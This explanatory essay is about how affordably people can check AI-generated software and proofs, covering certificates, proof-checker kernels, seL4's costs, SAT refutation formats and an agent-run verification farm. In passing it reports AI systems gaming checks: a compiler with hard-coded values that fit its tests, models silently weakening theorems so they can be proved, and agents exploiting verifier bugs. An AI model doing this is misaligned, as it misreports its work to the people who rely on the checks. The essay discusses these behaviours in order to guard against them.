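# Can people afford to check what AI designs? Proofs, certificates and the requirements for a trustworthy verifier

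## What a reviewer must check, and what a machine can check

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program, circuit or other design meets a precise description of what it must do. Alan Turing and John von Neumann sketched informal versions of it in the 1940s, but the work was so slow and expensive that engineers mostly kept it for small or critical systems. AI has changed the economics of verification because AI systems produce designs faster than people can read them and can now write the proofs as well.

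Early in 2026, Anthropic used parallel AI agents to build a 100,000-line compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions, in two weeks for less than $20,000. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (Leonardo de Moura, 2026) points out that nobody was formally verifying the result. Someone still has to decide whether to use the compiler, but a reviewer who got through 200 lines an hour would need 500 hours to read it, about three months of full-time work. Careful reading can also miss bugs. Heartbleed, a bug in the encryption library OpenSSL that exposed the private communications of millions of people, went undetected through two years of code review.

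### Three questions

The decision depends on whether the specification (the precise statement of what the design must do) matches what people want, whether the design meets the specification, and whether the program that checks the design is correct.

De Moura describes an experiment in which Kim Morrison, an engineer at the organisation that develops Lean, had an AI agent rewrite the compression library zlib in Lean, a language for both programs and proofs. The agent then proved that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original, at every compression level, for any input smaller than 1,073,741,824 bytes. Lean checked the proof, so the program has that property, but a reviewer must still judge whether it is the property a user wants. A "compressor" and "decompressor" that both copied their input unchanged would have it too. The theorem doesn't establish that the output is smaller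 than the input or that other zlib programs can read it. The evidence for compatibility was that the Lean version passed the library's existing test suite.

*How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof* (Pollack, 1997) separates the formal question of whether a file contains a derivation in a given logic, which a machine can answer, from the informal question of what the derived theorem means. No machine can answer the second question, because it requires comparing a formal statement with an informal idea. For software, that comparison can be political as well as technical, because a specification for a voting system or a medical device, as de Moura observes, encodes values.

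If each checker needs another tool to verify it, the result is an infinite regress. Barendregt (2007), in *Proofs of Correctness in Mathematics and Industry*, argued that the regress can stop only at a tool of "basic simplicity", one that people can inspect for themselves.

### Answers that come with a certificate

The easiest way to find out whether an answer is right is often to require whoever produced it to supply a certificate, which is evidence that is simple to check. Futility Closet's *The Clever Way* (2020) reprints the mathematician Carl Pomerance's recollection of a contest in which he had to factor 8,051. He spent a couple of minutes looking for a shortcut, gave up, began trying divisors, and ran out of time. Trying the primes in order takes 23 divisions to reach 83, the first that works. The shortcut was to write 8,051 as 8,100 − 49, or 90² − 7², which factors as (90 − 7)(90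 + 7) = 83 × 97. The two factors serve as a certificate because one multiplication checks them, even if the solver found them by a lucky guess.

The wording of the task matters even here. If the task is to find two whole numbers whose product is 8,051, then 1 × 8,051 is a correct but useless answer. The task has to require that both numbers exceed 1.

*Program Correctness through Self-Certification*, by Kedar Namjoshi and Lenore Zuck, gives a general definition of a validation function V, which takes an input x, an output y and a witness w, and returns true or false. V is sound if V(x, y, w) is true only when y is a correct output for x, so no witness can get a wrong answer accepted. It is complete if every correct pair x, y has some witness that makes V true. Both properties matter, because a function that always returns false is sound but accepts no correct outputs.

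A sorting program, for example, must put its output in order and return exactly the items it was given. A checker can confirm the order in one pass through the list. Confirming that the items match is about as hard as sorting the list again, unless the program also reports each item's position in the input, in which case one more pass is enough. These positions serve as a certificate. The certificate depends only on the definition of sorting, so the same small checker works for any sorting program that supplies one.

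Certifying each run of a program can take much less work than proving that the program always works correctly. Namjoshi and Zuck cite a 1,000-line compiler step whose correctness took 10,000 lines of proof and more than a person-year to establish. Making a similar step emit a certificate on each run took 200 extra lines and three person-weeks. Certificates guarantee less, because they cover only the runs that have happened. That is fine for a compiler, which can stop and report an error, but much less so for a controller in flight.

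Not every correct answer has such a convenient certificate. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions whose "yes" answers have short certificates that a program can check quickly. In Wayne's *Intractability II*, "short" and "quickly" mean that the certificate's length and the checking time grow no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. An example is whether some route on a map of towns and roads visits every town exactly once. The route itself is the certificate for a "yes", but the obvious evidence for a "no" is a list of every possible ordering of the towns with a missing road marked in each, and 20 towns have about 2.4 quintillion orderings.

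The class co-NP is the counterpart of NP for questions whose "no" answers have short certificates. Researchers conjecture that the two classes differ. *Relationships among Classes* gives the intuition that evidence that a puzzle has a solution looks quite different from evidence that it has none. If the conjecture is true, no method will give a short certificate for every map that lacks such a route. The conjecture is still unproven, and a proof would also show that P ≠ NP, meaning that some questions whose answers can be checked quickly cannot be solved quickly. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP that Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes as a long-standing "warmup" for it.

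A claim that something is impossible can still be easy to check. If a network can't be drawn on paper without crossing lines, it always contains one of two small forbidden patterns, and showing that pattern is enough to prove the claim. In other cases a program can write out a step-by-step proof that no solution exists, but the proof may be long.

### Proof assistants and their kernels

Claims about every possible input to a program, or about every whole number, need a step-by-step proof too. Proof assistants are software for writing and checking such proofs; the best known are Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle. As with factoring, checking a proof is easier than finding one. No program can decide for every mathematical statement whether a proof exists, but a program can check whether a given text is a proof of a given statement, as Barendregt and Wiedijk explain in *The Challenge of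 Computer Mathematics*.

In Lean, a person or an AI writes a script that calls tactics, small programs that fill in reasoning steps. The tactics build a proof term, which spells out the whole argument in Lean's underlying logic. The kernel, a small separate component, then checks that every step in the term follows the rules of the logic and that the term proves the claimed statement. According to the Lean manual, a bug in a tactic may waste time but cannot make a false theorem pass, because the kernel checks whatever the tactic produces.

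A proof checker's kernel should be small enough for a person to inspect, and de Moura puts a suitable one at a few thousand lines. The Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn, who built one of the first proof-checking systems in 1968, observed that the checker can stay that easy to inspect even when a proof fills megabytes. A proof assistant meets the de Bruijn criterion if a small independent program can check its proofs. Paulson writes in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (2022) that the main selling point is that someone who completely distrusts the proof can write the checker. It then doesn't matter who wrote the proof, just as it doesn't matter who proposed 83 × 97. According to Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions*, users can already export a proof and run it through Nanoda, a checker that other programmers wrote in a different language.

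A large checker lacks this advantage. Pollack reports that J Moore, who helped to build the early prover NQTHM, said that for years its code was longer than all the proofs it had checked, so a sceptic would have done better to read the proofs.

Isabelle instead uses the LCF architecture. It performs each proof step without keeping a record, and relies on the programming language to ensure that only the kernel can create theorems. This saves a great deal of memory, but, as Paulson acknowledges, a sceptic has no certificate to check elsewhere and must trust the kernel.

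Kernels can have bugs. Cook's *Automation and Validation* treats this risk as remote, since a false result gets through only if a wrong proof happens to exploit an unknown error in the prover. That reasoning applies better to honest mistakes than to AI. A system that generates proofs by the million and keeps whatever the kernel accepts is in effect searching for such errors, even if nobody intended it to. Lean's developers make the same distinction in their manual, which puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the "malicious" category and prescribes stricter checks for them.

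### The statement still needs a reader

In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark uses "vericoding" to mean a division of labour built on these tools. A person writes the specification, and an AI writes both the program and a proof that it meets the specification. The person needs only a small proof checker to check the proof, but the specification must also be right, and it is easy to get wrong.

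*…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a Xena blog post by Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who has spent years formalising mathematics in Lean, gives two lines of Lean that look like a statement of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The two lines mean that aⁿ + bⁿ differs from cⁿ whenever a, b, c and n belong to ℕ and n is at least 3.

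The symbol ℕ stands for the natural numbers, which include zero in Lean. If a, b and c are 0 and n is 3, the equation holds, so the statement is false. Lean still compiles it because it is well-formed. Requiring a, b and c to be greater than zero fixes the error.

This mistake would show up quickly, since a sound kernel accepts no proof of a false statement. A misstatement that happens to be true is more dangerous. In Lean's natural numbers, 0 − 1 equals 0, a convention that saves users from stating many side conditions. Suppose a specification for a payment program uses natural numbers and requires that the balance minus the withdrawal never fall below zero. Every program meets this requirement, including one that pays out more than the account holds. An AI could prove in one line that such a program complies, and the kernel would correctly accept the proof.

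Specifications for real-world systems are especially prone to this. Paulson complains about computer-security proofs whose models favour the result their authors wanted. While working for Amazon's drone programme, Cook looked into formally verified collision-avoidance software and found that the guarantee assumed that aircraft flew at exactly constant velocity and exactly the same altitude.

According to Pollack, a person must read the formal statement, any assumptions left unproved, and every definition the statement depends on, including the definitions behind those definitions. Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, gives much the same list and sees it as a way to scale human oversight, since a person can understand the statement without holding the proof in mind. The list is very short for Fermat's Last Theorem, but it can be long for other statements. Buzzard describes a statement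 of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, that rests on more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond Lean's standard mathematical library.

### Four costs and five conditions

Four separate costs are at work here, and they grow for different reasons.

Producing the formal proof used to take the most work. Barendregt and Wiedijk estimated that formalising one page of an undergraduate textbook took about one working week. AI has cut this time sharply. De Moura reports that one mathematician working with an AI agent formalised the Prime Number Theorem in three weeks, while an earlier effort took dozens of contributors more than a year. Running the check takes machine time and memory, and longer proofs need more of both. Buzzard ran out of memory trying to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, then succeeded on a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores and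 500 gigabytes of memory.

A reviewer must read the statement and its definitions, and examine the trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for an accepted result to be true (the kernel, the axioms, the compiler and the hardware). Neither task necessarily grows with the length of the proof. Fermat's Last Theorem would still take two lines to state if its proof were ten times longer. People can also share the work of examining the trusted base, because one well-examined kernel can check everyone's proofs, but someone still has to read the statement of each new claim.

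A verifier is feasible, on this account, when five conditions hold.

1. **Someone can state the requirement formally**, and the formal statement matches what people want. "Returns the original file" passes easily. "Is safe to fly near people" may not.
2. **A certificate of manageable size exists.** Some true claims may have none, particularly claims that no solution exists.
3. **The checker is sound against any prover**, including one far more capable than the checker. Tests fail this condition. Anthropic's AI-built compiler, de Moura notes, contained hard-coded values that satisfied its test suite and would not generalise.
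4. **The machine cost is affordable** for the people who need to run the check, who may not own 500 gigabytes of memory.
5. **The human reading fits the reviewer's time and skill.** Axiom, an AI company, has a Lean-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite symmetries. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library, and Buzzard had yet to meet anyone who claimed to have checked carefully those of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases. The best evidence that the statement is right, in Buzzard's view, is that the system managed to prove it.

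## seL4 and the cost of proofs written by hand

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that has unrestricted access to the hardware and keeps other programs apart. (It has nothing to do with the kernel of a proof assistant.) A fault in it can crash or expose everything that runs on top. In 2009 a team in Sydney finished a proof in Isabelle that most of seL4's 8,700 lines of C code behave as their specification requires. People wrote the proof by hand and kept unusually good records, so seL4 has become the usual yardstick for what it costs to prove real software correct.

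### What the team proved

*seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) describes the kernel at three levels of detail. The abstract specification, 4,900 lines of Isabelle, defines what happens when a program asks the kernel for a service, but not how. The executable specification adds the data structures and algorithms. The team generated it automatically from a prototype in the programming language Haskell. The third level is the C code, which the team then wrote by hand so that it would run fast.

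The proof connects these levels by refinement. One description refines another if it allows only behavior that the other also allows. For example, an abstract specification might let the kernel run any program that is ready, while the code picks one by a fixed rule.

To prove refinement, the team defined a relation that matches states of a more detailed machine with states of a more abstract one. They showed that if a detailed state s matches an abstract state σ, and the detailed machine can move from s to s′, then the abstract machine can move from σ to some σ′ that matches s′. So if the two machines start in matching states, the abstract machine can keep matching the detailed one for any number of steps. The team proved that the executable specification refines the abstract one and that the C code refines the executable one, so the C code refines the abstract specification.

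The proof covers every possible behaviour of the programs running on the kernel, including malicious ones, so if the team's assumptions hold, no program can make the kernel crash or loop forever.

In 2009 the seL4 team assumed the correctness of the compiler, the hardware, 600 lines of assembly code, the handling of the processor's caches, and 1,200 lines of C that start the kernel. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, puts the verified part at 7,500 lines.

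The team later removed the compiler from the trusted base. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes a tool that proves that the compiled machine code matches the meaning the proof gives to the C code. The team found no genuine compiler faults, only small, harmless mismatches. Other assumptions remain. According to *seL4* (Heiser, 2026), the proofs still cover only a single processor core and cannot rule out leaks of one program's secrets to another through timing. They guarantee nothing if the hardware does not behave correctly.

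### What the proof cost

The figure people usually quote is 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. It combines work that another project could reuse with work specific to seL4. The 2014 paper breaks the effort down:

| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 |
| General proof tools and libraries | 9 |
| Abstract and executable specifications | 0.5 |
| Proof that the executable specification refines the abstract one | 8 |
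| Proof that the C code refines the executable specification | 3 |

Gernot Heiser, one of seL4's designers, complains in *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (microkerneldude, 2025) that other researchers keep quoting the larger figures. People wrote roughly 165,000 of the lines, and software generated the rest. The proof of seL4 itself took 11 person-years.

Klein and colleagues estimate that a team using the same methods could verify a similar new kernel in 6 person-years, or build and verify it in 8, twice what a standard cost model predicts for building such a kernel with ordinary methods. They put seL4's cost at $362 per line of code and estimate that repeating the work for a similar kernel would cost $127 per line. The industry rule of thumb for the second-highest level of Common Criteria, an international security standard, is about $1,000 per line, and that level requires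 no proof about the code.

Most of the effort went into proving invariants, which are facts that must hold before and after every kernel operation. For example, if a program holds permission to reply to a thread (a running strand of a program), that thread must be waiting for a reply. The team proved more than 150 invariants, which took about 80% of the work in the larger refinement proof. They took this much work because the team had to check each one against every operation in the kernel, any of which might break it.

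This also explains why the effort of proof rises so quickly with size. The microkerneldude post cites research in which the length of a proof grew with the square of the length of the statement. If verifying a specification of size S takes cS² effort, doubling its size quadruples the effort. Splitting it into k independent parts of equal size would reduce the total to k × c(S/k)², or cS²/k, plus the effort of proving that the parts work together. Heiser doubts this would help with seL4, because almost everything in the kernel depends on everything else.

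Changes to the code had very uneven costs:

- **Small optimisations** that took about a day to write took one person two or three days to verify.
- **A self-contained new system call** took a day to design and write, and less than a week to verify.
- **Interrupts, page tables and address spaces**, which affected much of the kernel, took several months to build and another 1.5 to 2 person-years to verify.
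- **A new kind of single-use permission** changed less than 5% of the code but broke invariants throughout the kernel. Repairing the proof took about a person-year, or 17% of the original proof effort.

New hardware adds work too. Extending the security proofs to 64-bit Arm processors required new proof techniques, according to a talk listed in the conference programme (seL4, 2026). The proofs now run to well over a million lines. Heiser thinks such effort makes sense only for software that many systems will reuse.

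Mathematicians have put similar effort into formal proof. The Kepler conjecture is that no arrangement of equal spheres fills space more densely than the way grocers stack oranges. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998 that relied on long computer calculations, and after years of checking, the referees were still only 99% certain of it. A team led by Hales then spent about 20 work-years on a formal proof of some 500,000 lines. Once the basic definitions are in place, the conjecture takes only a few lines to state, far fewer than the 4,900 lines of specification someone has to read to know what seL4 does.

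### What the effort bought

Before the team began verifying the C code in earnest, student projects and a port to another processor had exposed 16 defects in it. The proof exposed another 144. Klein and colleagues report that most were typos, misreadings of the specification or places someone had forgotten to update, but that many could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole. In one case, the hardware returned 0xFF to signal that no interrupt was waiting, but the code compared it with zero.

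The comparison slightly favors proof, since nobody had tried to test the C code exhaustively. Researchers at the University of Utah ran a harder test on CompCert, a C compiler with a proof in Rocq that the code it produces behaves like the source program. Their tool, Csmith, generated random valid C programs. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers and ran the results. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler had a bug. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to compiler developers.

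CompCert had bugs too, but they were outside what its developers had proved, in an unverified early stage of the compiler and in an incomplete description of the target processor. The seL4 project's page on its proofs quotes the study as saying that, after about six years of processor time, Csmith could find no case in which the CompCert version under development in early 2011 produced wrong code. The study also found that CompCert had none of the optimiser bugs that the researchers had found in every other compiler they tested.

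Pedro Fonseca and colleagues reached a similar result in 2017 for distributed systems, programs that run across several machines. They reviewed and tested three such systems that other researchers had verified (IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar) and found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. None of the bugs were in the protocols that the proofs covered. Most were in the thin layer of ordinary code that connected the verified part to the network and the disk, and the rest were in the specifications and the verification tools.

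Both studies suggest that proof removes the errors it covers, and also where to look for those that remain. The seL4 project still tests the code that its proofs assume is correct.

### From tests to full proof

Bounded checking and automatic solvers are cheaper alternatives to a proof like seL4's. In bounded checking, a program checks every possible run up to some limit, such as ten passes through each loop. With an automatic solver, people write the specification and some intermediate facts, and the solver tries to prove the rest for inputs of any size.

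| Method | What it costs | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Writing tests and running them | Faults that the chosen inputs trigger | Faults on any other input |
| Bounded checking | Stating a property, plus machine time that can rise steeply with the limit | Every violation of that property within the limit | Violations in longer runs, and properties nobody stated |
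| Automatic solver | A specification and hints: 33,000 lines of proof for 7,000 lines of code in Ironclad, a verified software system | Violations of the specification on any input | Properties too complex for the solver, errors in the specification, and faults in unproved code |
| Full proof in a proof assistant | 11 person-years for seL4, not counting tools | Violations of the specification on any input, including complex properties | Errors in the specification and false assumptions |

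The main advantage of full proof over automatic solvers is that it can prove more complicated properties. The microkerneldude post compares six verified systems and suggests that verification with solvers might take about a fifth as much proof for a specification of the same size, though Heiser warns against drawing strong conclusions from so few systems. Heiser also sees almost no chance that automatic solvers will soon verify anything as complex as seL4.

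The post mainly criticizes papers that measure progress by lines of proof per line of code. Proving that a sorting program's output is in order takes fewer lines than also proving that the output contains exactly the original items, even though the code is the same. A low ratio may just mean that the developers proved less.

### How AI has changed the price

Knowing how quickly an expert can work without AI helps in judging how much AI saves. *Papers with computer-checked proofs* (Bernstein, 2025) gives start and end dates for formal proofs that accompany four pieces of research by Bernstein, a mathematician and cryptographer. Bernstein wrote them between 2020 and 2023, spending roughly two to four weeks on each while also doing other things. The first was Bernstein's first project with a proof assistant.

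Those were favourable conditions, since Bernstein already understood the mathematics and the existing libraries covered most of the background. The libraries lacked much of the background for two other papers, and Bernstein estimates that adding it would take a few months per paper.

*Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) gives a more direct comparison. It was written by one of the developers of CertiRocq, a verified compiler for functional programming languages. In February 2026 the developer asked Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, to prove the correctness of a compiler stage that rewrites programs into a simpler form. Claude Code produced a complete proof of about 7,800 lines in roughly 96 hours. The developer had spent several months writing a comparable proof by hand.

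The AI had that earlier proof, for a related stage of the compiler, to use as a model. The developer wrote none of the new proof but supplied expertise, telling the AI which part to tackle next and, in a few places where it got stuck, working out the reasoning and explaining it in ordinary language. Otherwise the AI wrote proof scripts, ran them through Rocq and corrected the errors, sometimes for many hours unattended.

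The AI wrote only about two and a half times as many lines per day as Bernstein, who once wrote 9,317 lines in 12 days. But many of those lines came from copying and pasting, and Bernstein calls such counts "terribly misleading". The CertiRocq comparison is better because the same person reports on two similar proofs, but it is a single case, and the AI could build on the first proof.

The same account mentions a larger project by Ilya Sergey, a programming-languages researcher. Sergey reported using AI coding assistants to write a 39,000-line Lean proof about the borrow checker of Move, a language for blockchain programs. A borrow checker rejects programs that might use references to data unsafely. The proof took less than a month, but the account gives no figure for the time Sergey spent guiding the assistants, so the saving in expert labour is hard to estimate.

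AI can also reproduce much of the seL4 proof. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* describes a system that combines a language model with Isabelle's automation and proves up to 77.6% of the theorems in a benchmark drawn from seL4. However, the seL4 team had already formulated those theorems, so the benchmark doesn't test the ability to find the right invariants, which was a large part of the original work.

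### Specifications have not become cheaper to read

Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that AI will bring formal verification into mainstream software engineering. For most software, bugs cost less than the proofs that would prevent them, partly because users bear much of the cost of bugs. Kleppmann cites seL4, which needed half a person-day of proof work for every line of C. Excluding the work on reusable tools, the figure was closer to a quarter of a day, still far too much for most software. If AI makes proofs much cheaper, many more programs become worth verifying.

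Kleppmann accepts that the difficulty will then shift to the specification, but expects writing one to be much less work than writing proofs by hand. seL4's records support this, at least for the first draft of a specification. The abstract specification took about four person-months, against 11 person-years for the proof. If the proof had taken no work, the kernel and both specifications would have taken 2.7 person-years, less than the 4 that the cost model predicts for ordinary development.

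During the first refinement proof, the seL4 team made some 300 changes to the abstract specification and 200 to the executable one. About half of the changes fixed bugs in the algorithms or design, and the rest made the proof easier. People found those problems because they had to work through the proof themselves. An AI that finds a mismatch can report it, but someone must decide whether the design or the specification is wrong. The AI can also change the theorem instead of reporting the mismatch. The CertiRocq developer warns that models sometimes silently weaken a statement to make it easier to prove.

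Reading seL4's abstract specification would also take about 25 hours at the 200 lines an hour assumed earlier for code review, compared with about 44 hours for its C code. The specification uses simpler concepts than the code, but it is written in Isabelle, which fewer engineers can read than C.

Further proofs can give reviewers something more direct to check. Klein and colleagues proved that seL4 prevents programs from changing data without permission. This took only 7.4 person-months because they could work from the abstract specification. Proving that seL4 keeps data confidential took 40.7 person-months and uncovered ways for information to leak that surprised people who had worked on seL4 for years. The team dealt with most of these leaks by adding conditions on how users set up the system, so anyone relying on the guarantee has to read and meet those conditions.

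Formal proofs in mathematics also take a lot of work to write by hand. For a paper on error-correcting codes, Bernstein wrote one set of proofs in Lean in 15 days and another in the proof assistant HOL Light in 12, then spent a week on an appendix. The appendix includes 25 pages that explain the formal definitions and set each theorem beside its ordinary mathematical version. AI could shorten the 27 days of proof writing, but a sceptical reader would still have to read the 25 pages.

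## Certificates for solver answers

Automatic solvers need far less human labour than a proof like seL4's, but they are large programs that change often. Anyone who accepts a solver's answer without checking it has to trust all that code. The simplest kind, a SAT solver, takes a formula whose variables can be true or false and looks for values that make the formula true. The formula is satisfiable if such values exist and unsatisfiable otherwise.

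A "yes" is easy to certify because the values the solver found are the certificate, as with the route that visits every town. "Unsatisfiable" and "optimal" have no certificate as simple. For "optimal", anyone can confirm that the proposed solution works and calculate its objective value, but those checks don't show whether a better solution exists.

Engineers who use solvers to check designs usually hope for the answer "unsatisfiable". They write a formula that describes the design and a violation of some requirement, and "unsatisfiable" means that no input produces the violation. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) lists security analyses whose strongest results take this form, such as finding that a hardware design leaks no secrets through its timing or that a protocol has no attack within the model studied. Hardware engineers also use solvers to show that no input makes two circuits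 behave differently. An engineer can expose a falsely reported violation by trying the input the solver gives, but nothing alerts the engineer when the solver wrongly reports that there is no violation.

### A refutation in two steps

SAT solvers work on lists of clauses. Each clause offers some alternatives, at least one of which must hold. Philipp gives an example with four clauses:

1. x or y
2. x or not y
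3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

Each clause rules out one of the four combinations of values for x and y, so no combination is left. Listing combinations works for two variables, but 100 variables have about 10³⁰. A solver instead derives new clauses until it reaches a contradiction, which here takes two steps:

- **Step 5 adds the clause "x".** Suppose x is false. Clause 1 then requires y to be true, which makes clause 2 false. So x must be true.
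- **Step 6 adds the empty clause**, which has no alternatives and so can never hold. Clause 5 makes x true, clause 3 then requires y to be true, and that makes clause 4 false.

Any values that satisfied the original four clauses would also satisfy the clauses derived from them. Nothing satisfies the empty clause, so the original formula is unsatisfiable.

Solvers can record such a refutation in a format called LRAT. With x written as 1 and y as 2, the whole certificate is:

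```
5 1 0 1 2 0
6 0 5 3 4 0
```

Each line gives the new clause's number, its contents, a zero, a list of hints and a final zero. The first line means that clause 5 consists of x and follows from clauses 1 and 2, used in that order.

### Why the checker can be so small

An older format, DRAT, lists the new clauses without hints. To check step 5, a DRAT checker must work out which earlier clauses lead to the contradiction. It repeatedly looks for a clause with only one alternative left, since that alternative must then hold. According to *Efficient Certified RAT Verification* (Cruz-Filipe, Heule and colleagues, 2016), a single step may require thousands of these deductions. Finding such clauses quickly relies on intricate data structures that are hard to reproduce in the programming languages of proof assistants.

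The hints in an LRAT proof list the clauses the checker needs, so it doesn't have to search for them. For each clause except the last, the checker confirms that all but one of the alternatives are already false and records the remaining one as true. In the last clause, every alternative must already be false. If any of these checks fails, the checker rejects the proof.

*Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (Cruz-Filipe, Marques-Silva and Schneider-Kamp, 2016) introduced GRIT, the forerunner of LRAT, with a complete checker in 25 lines of Python. A faster version in C checked 280 proofs in 14 minutes, while drat-trim, a widely used DRAT checker, took more than a day. The 14 minutes exclude the time a modified drat-trim had already spent finding the hints, so the comparison overstates the new format's advantage.

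But nobody has to trust the program that finds the hints, because the team also wrote a checker in Rocq and proved that if it accepts a supposed proof for a formula, the formula is unsatisfiable. The theorem covers every input, including the output of a faulty solver or of an AI trying to get a false claim accepted. Other researchers have verified entire SAT solvers, but those run much more slowly than unverified ones, since the low-level tricks that make a solver fast are very hard to prove correct.

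LRAT proofs can also delete clauses, which saves memory. In one 491-gigabyte certificate, at most 0.2% of the added clauses were in use at any time. Deletions need no checking, because dropping a requirement can't make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. LRAT also allows some clauses that don't follow from the earlier ones, as long as adding them leaves a satisfiable formula satisfiable, much like assumptions made "without loss of generality" in mathematics.

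### A proof of 200 terabytes

Hints keep the checker small, but the certificate can still be very large. A Pythagorean triple is three positive whole numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. The mathematician Ronald Graham offered $100 for settling whether someone could colour every positive whole number red or blue without giving all three members of any triple the same colour. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, proved that this is impossible. Such a colouring exists for the numbers from 1 to 7,824, and a program can check it in a second, but the proof that none exists for the numbers from 1 to 7,825 takes up almost 200 terabytes.

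The encoding gives each number a variable, true for red and false for blue, and each triple two clauses, one requiring a red member and one requiring a blue member. A 19-line C program generates the formula. Swapping the colours in a valid colouring gives another valid one, so the team could fix the colour of the number 2,520 without loss of generality. This and another simplification left 14,672 clauses.

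The team split the problem into a million cases, each fixing the colours of 12 to 49 numbers. They produced a refutation for every case and a proof that the cases covered every possible colouring. Solving took about 35,000 hours of processor time, or two days on 800 cores, and checking took another 16,000 hours.

*Truth Without Comprehension* (2025) estimates that a mathematician reading 1,000 steps an hour would need centuries to read the proof. That estimate is far too low. Even at 1,000 bytes per step, the 200-terabyte proof would have 200 billion steps, which would take about 23,000 years to read without a break. Heule and colleagues call proofs of this kind "a giant heap of random information".

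People can follow the last step, though. Once the colour of 2,520 is fixed, every valid colouring of the numbers up to 7,824 gives 5,180 and 5,865 one colour and 625 and 7,800 the other. Each pair forms a Pythagorean triple with 7,825, so giving 7,825 either colour would make one of those triples a single colour. So far, only the computation shows that the four numbers must be coloured this way.

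Compression reduced the proof to 14 terabytes, still too much to share, so the team instead published a 68-gigabyte record of how they had split up the cases. The file is small because whoever checks the proof must first regenerate it, which takes about 13,000 processor hours. Checking it then takes another 16,000. *Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems* (Szeider, 2026) reports that the link to the file was dead by August 2026.

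Checking the refutations verified only part of the argument. In *Formally Verifying the Solution to the Boolean Pythagorean Triples Problem*, Cruz-Filipe, Marques-Silva and Schneider-Kamp pointed out that the link between the formula and the original question and the splitting into cases both rested on informal reasoning, and that nobody had verified the C program or the checker. They didn't claim that any of these was wrong. They stated the question in Rocq, proved that the encoding, the simplifications and the splitting were sound, and rechecked the refutations with a verified checker. Adding hints roughly doubled the size of the proof. A sceptic can now read the question as stated in Rocq and doesn't need to examine the C program.

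Szeider's tool, lrat-catcher, checks the certificate while the solver is still writing it, so the certificate is never stored, and turns the result into a Lean theorem. In one run it checked 174 terabytes of certificates for a geometry problem. Szeider does not claim the final theorem for that problem, because an earlier version of the tool recorded the results in a way that made them inconsistent with one another. Szeider does claim a theorem about colouring the numbers from 1 to 312, which required 25.9 terabytes of certificates. Solving took 4,045 processor hours and checking took 1,087.

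This method has two drawbacks. A sceptic has no certificate to download and must solve the problem again. The trusted base must also include Lean's compiler, because Lean runs the checker as compiled code and its kernel accepts the result without repeating the work.

Heule and colleagues asked whether their theorem had a proof that people could read. Ten years later ChatGPT found one, which Leng rewrote and published as *A new proof of two-color partition regularity of Pythagorean triples* (2026). The paper is short, but the proof relies on substantial earlier theorems. It represents the two colours as 1 and −1. If the members of a triple have colours p, q and r, then pq + pr + qr equals 3 when all three match and −1 otherwise. If no triple matched, the average of this sum over any collection of triples would be −1. Leng's proof takes averages over carefully chosen families of triples and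 shows that their limit can't be negative.

The new proof shows that every colouring fails eventually, but not that it fails by 7,825. That figure still comes from the 2016 computation, which *Pythagorean pairs in boxes of prime powers* (2026) cites for it. The problem remains open for an arbitrary finite number of colours. ChatGPT worked on that case for ten hours without finding a proof or a counterexample.

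### A verification farm run by AI agents

Program verifiers depend on solvers too. Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, turns a program and its specification into a series of queries for the SMT solver z3, which can reason about arithmetic and data structures as well as true-or-false variables. If z3 returns "unsatisfiable" for every query, Verus accepts the program. Its users therefore trust both z3 and the translation into queries. An AI agent rewarded for getting programs past Verus has an incentive to exploit mistakes in either.

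Philipp, who works at the German security company secunet, set out to remove as much of that trust as possible. AI agents, mostly running Claude Opus 5.5, wrote every theory, proof and line of code in what Philipp calls a verification farm. A person decided what to build and reviewed the specifications. The farm counts a solver's answer only if a verified checker accepts a certificate for it.

For each kind of certificate, the work went roughly as follows:

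1. Agents wrote a specification in Isabelle of what the solver's input means and what an accepted certificate must guarantee.
2. A person reviewed whether the specification matched the intention, while other agents searched for counterexamples. The farm then froze the specification, so that its tools refused changes by the agents implementing it. An agent that found a frozen specification unworkable could report the problem, with evidence, but not edit it.
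3. Agents proved in Isabelle that a checker met the specification, and Isabelle generated a slow reference version of that checker.
4. Other agents wrote a fast checker in Rust. They used Verus to verify it against a "mirror", a line-by-line copy of the Isabelle definitions.
5. A separate agent rebuilt everything from scratch and reran the checks, because the farm gives no weight to an agent's evidence about its own work.

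Each format therefore has two verified checkers with separate code and proofs, except that queries about fixed-width integers (bit-vectors) and floating-point numbers have only one. When both checkers run, a false certificate has to pass both to be accepted.

Everything the farm produces comes with a trust manifest, which lists what users must still trust, such as compilers, unproved assumptions and the code that reads input files. Each entry needs a justification. A tool checks the manifest against the assumptions and other proof shortcuts in the code and reports any mismatch.

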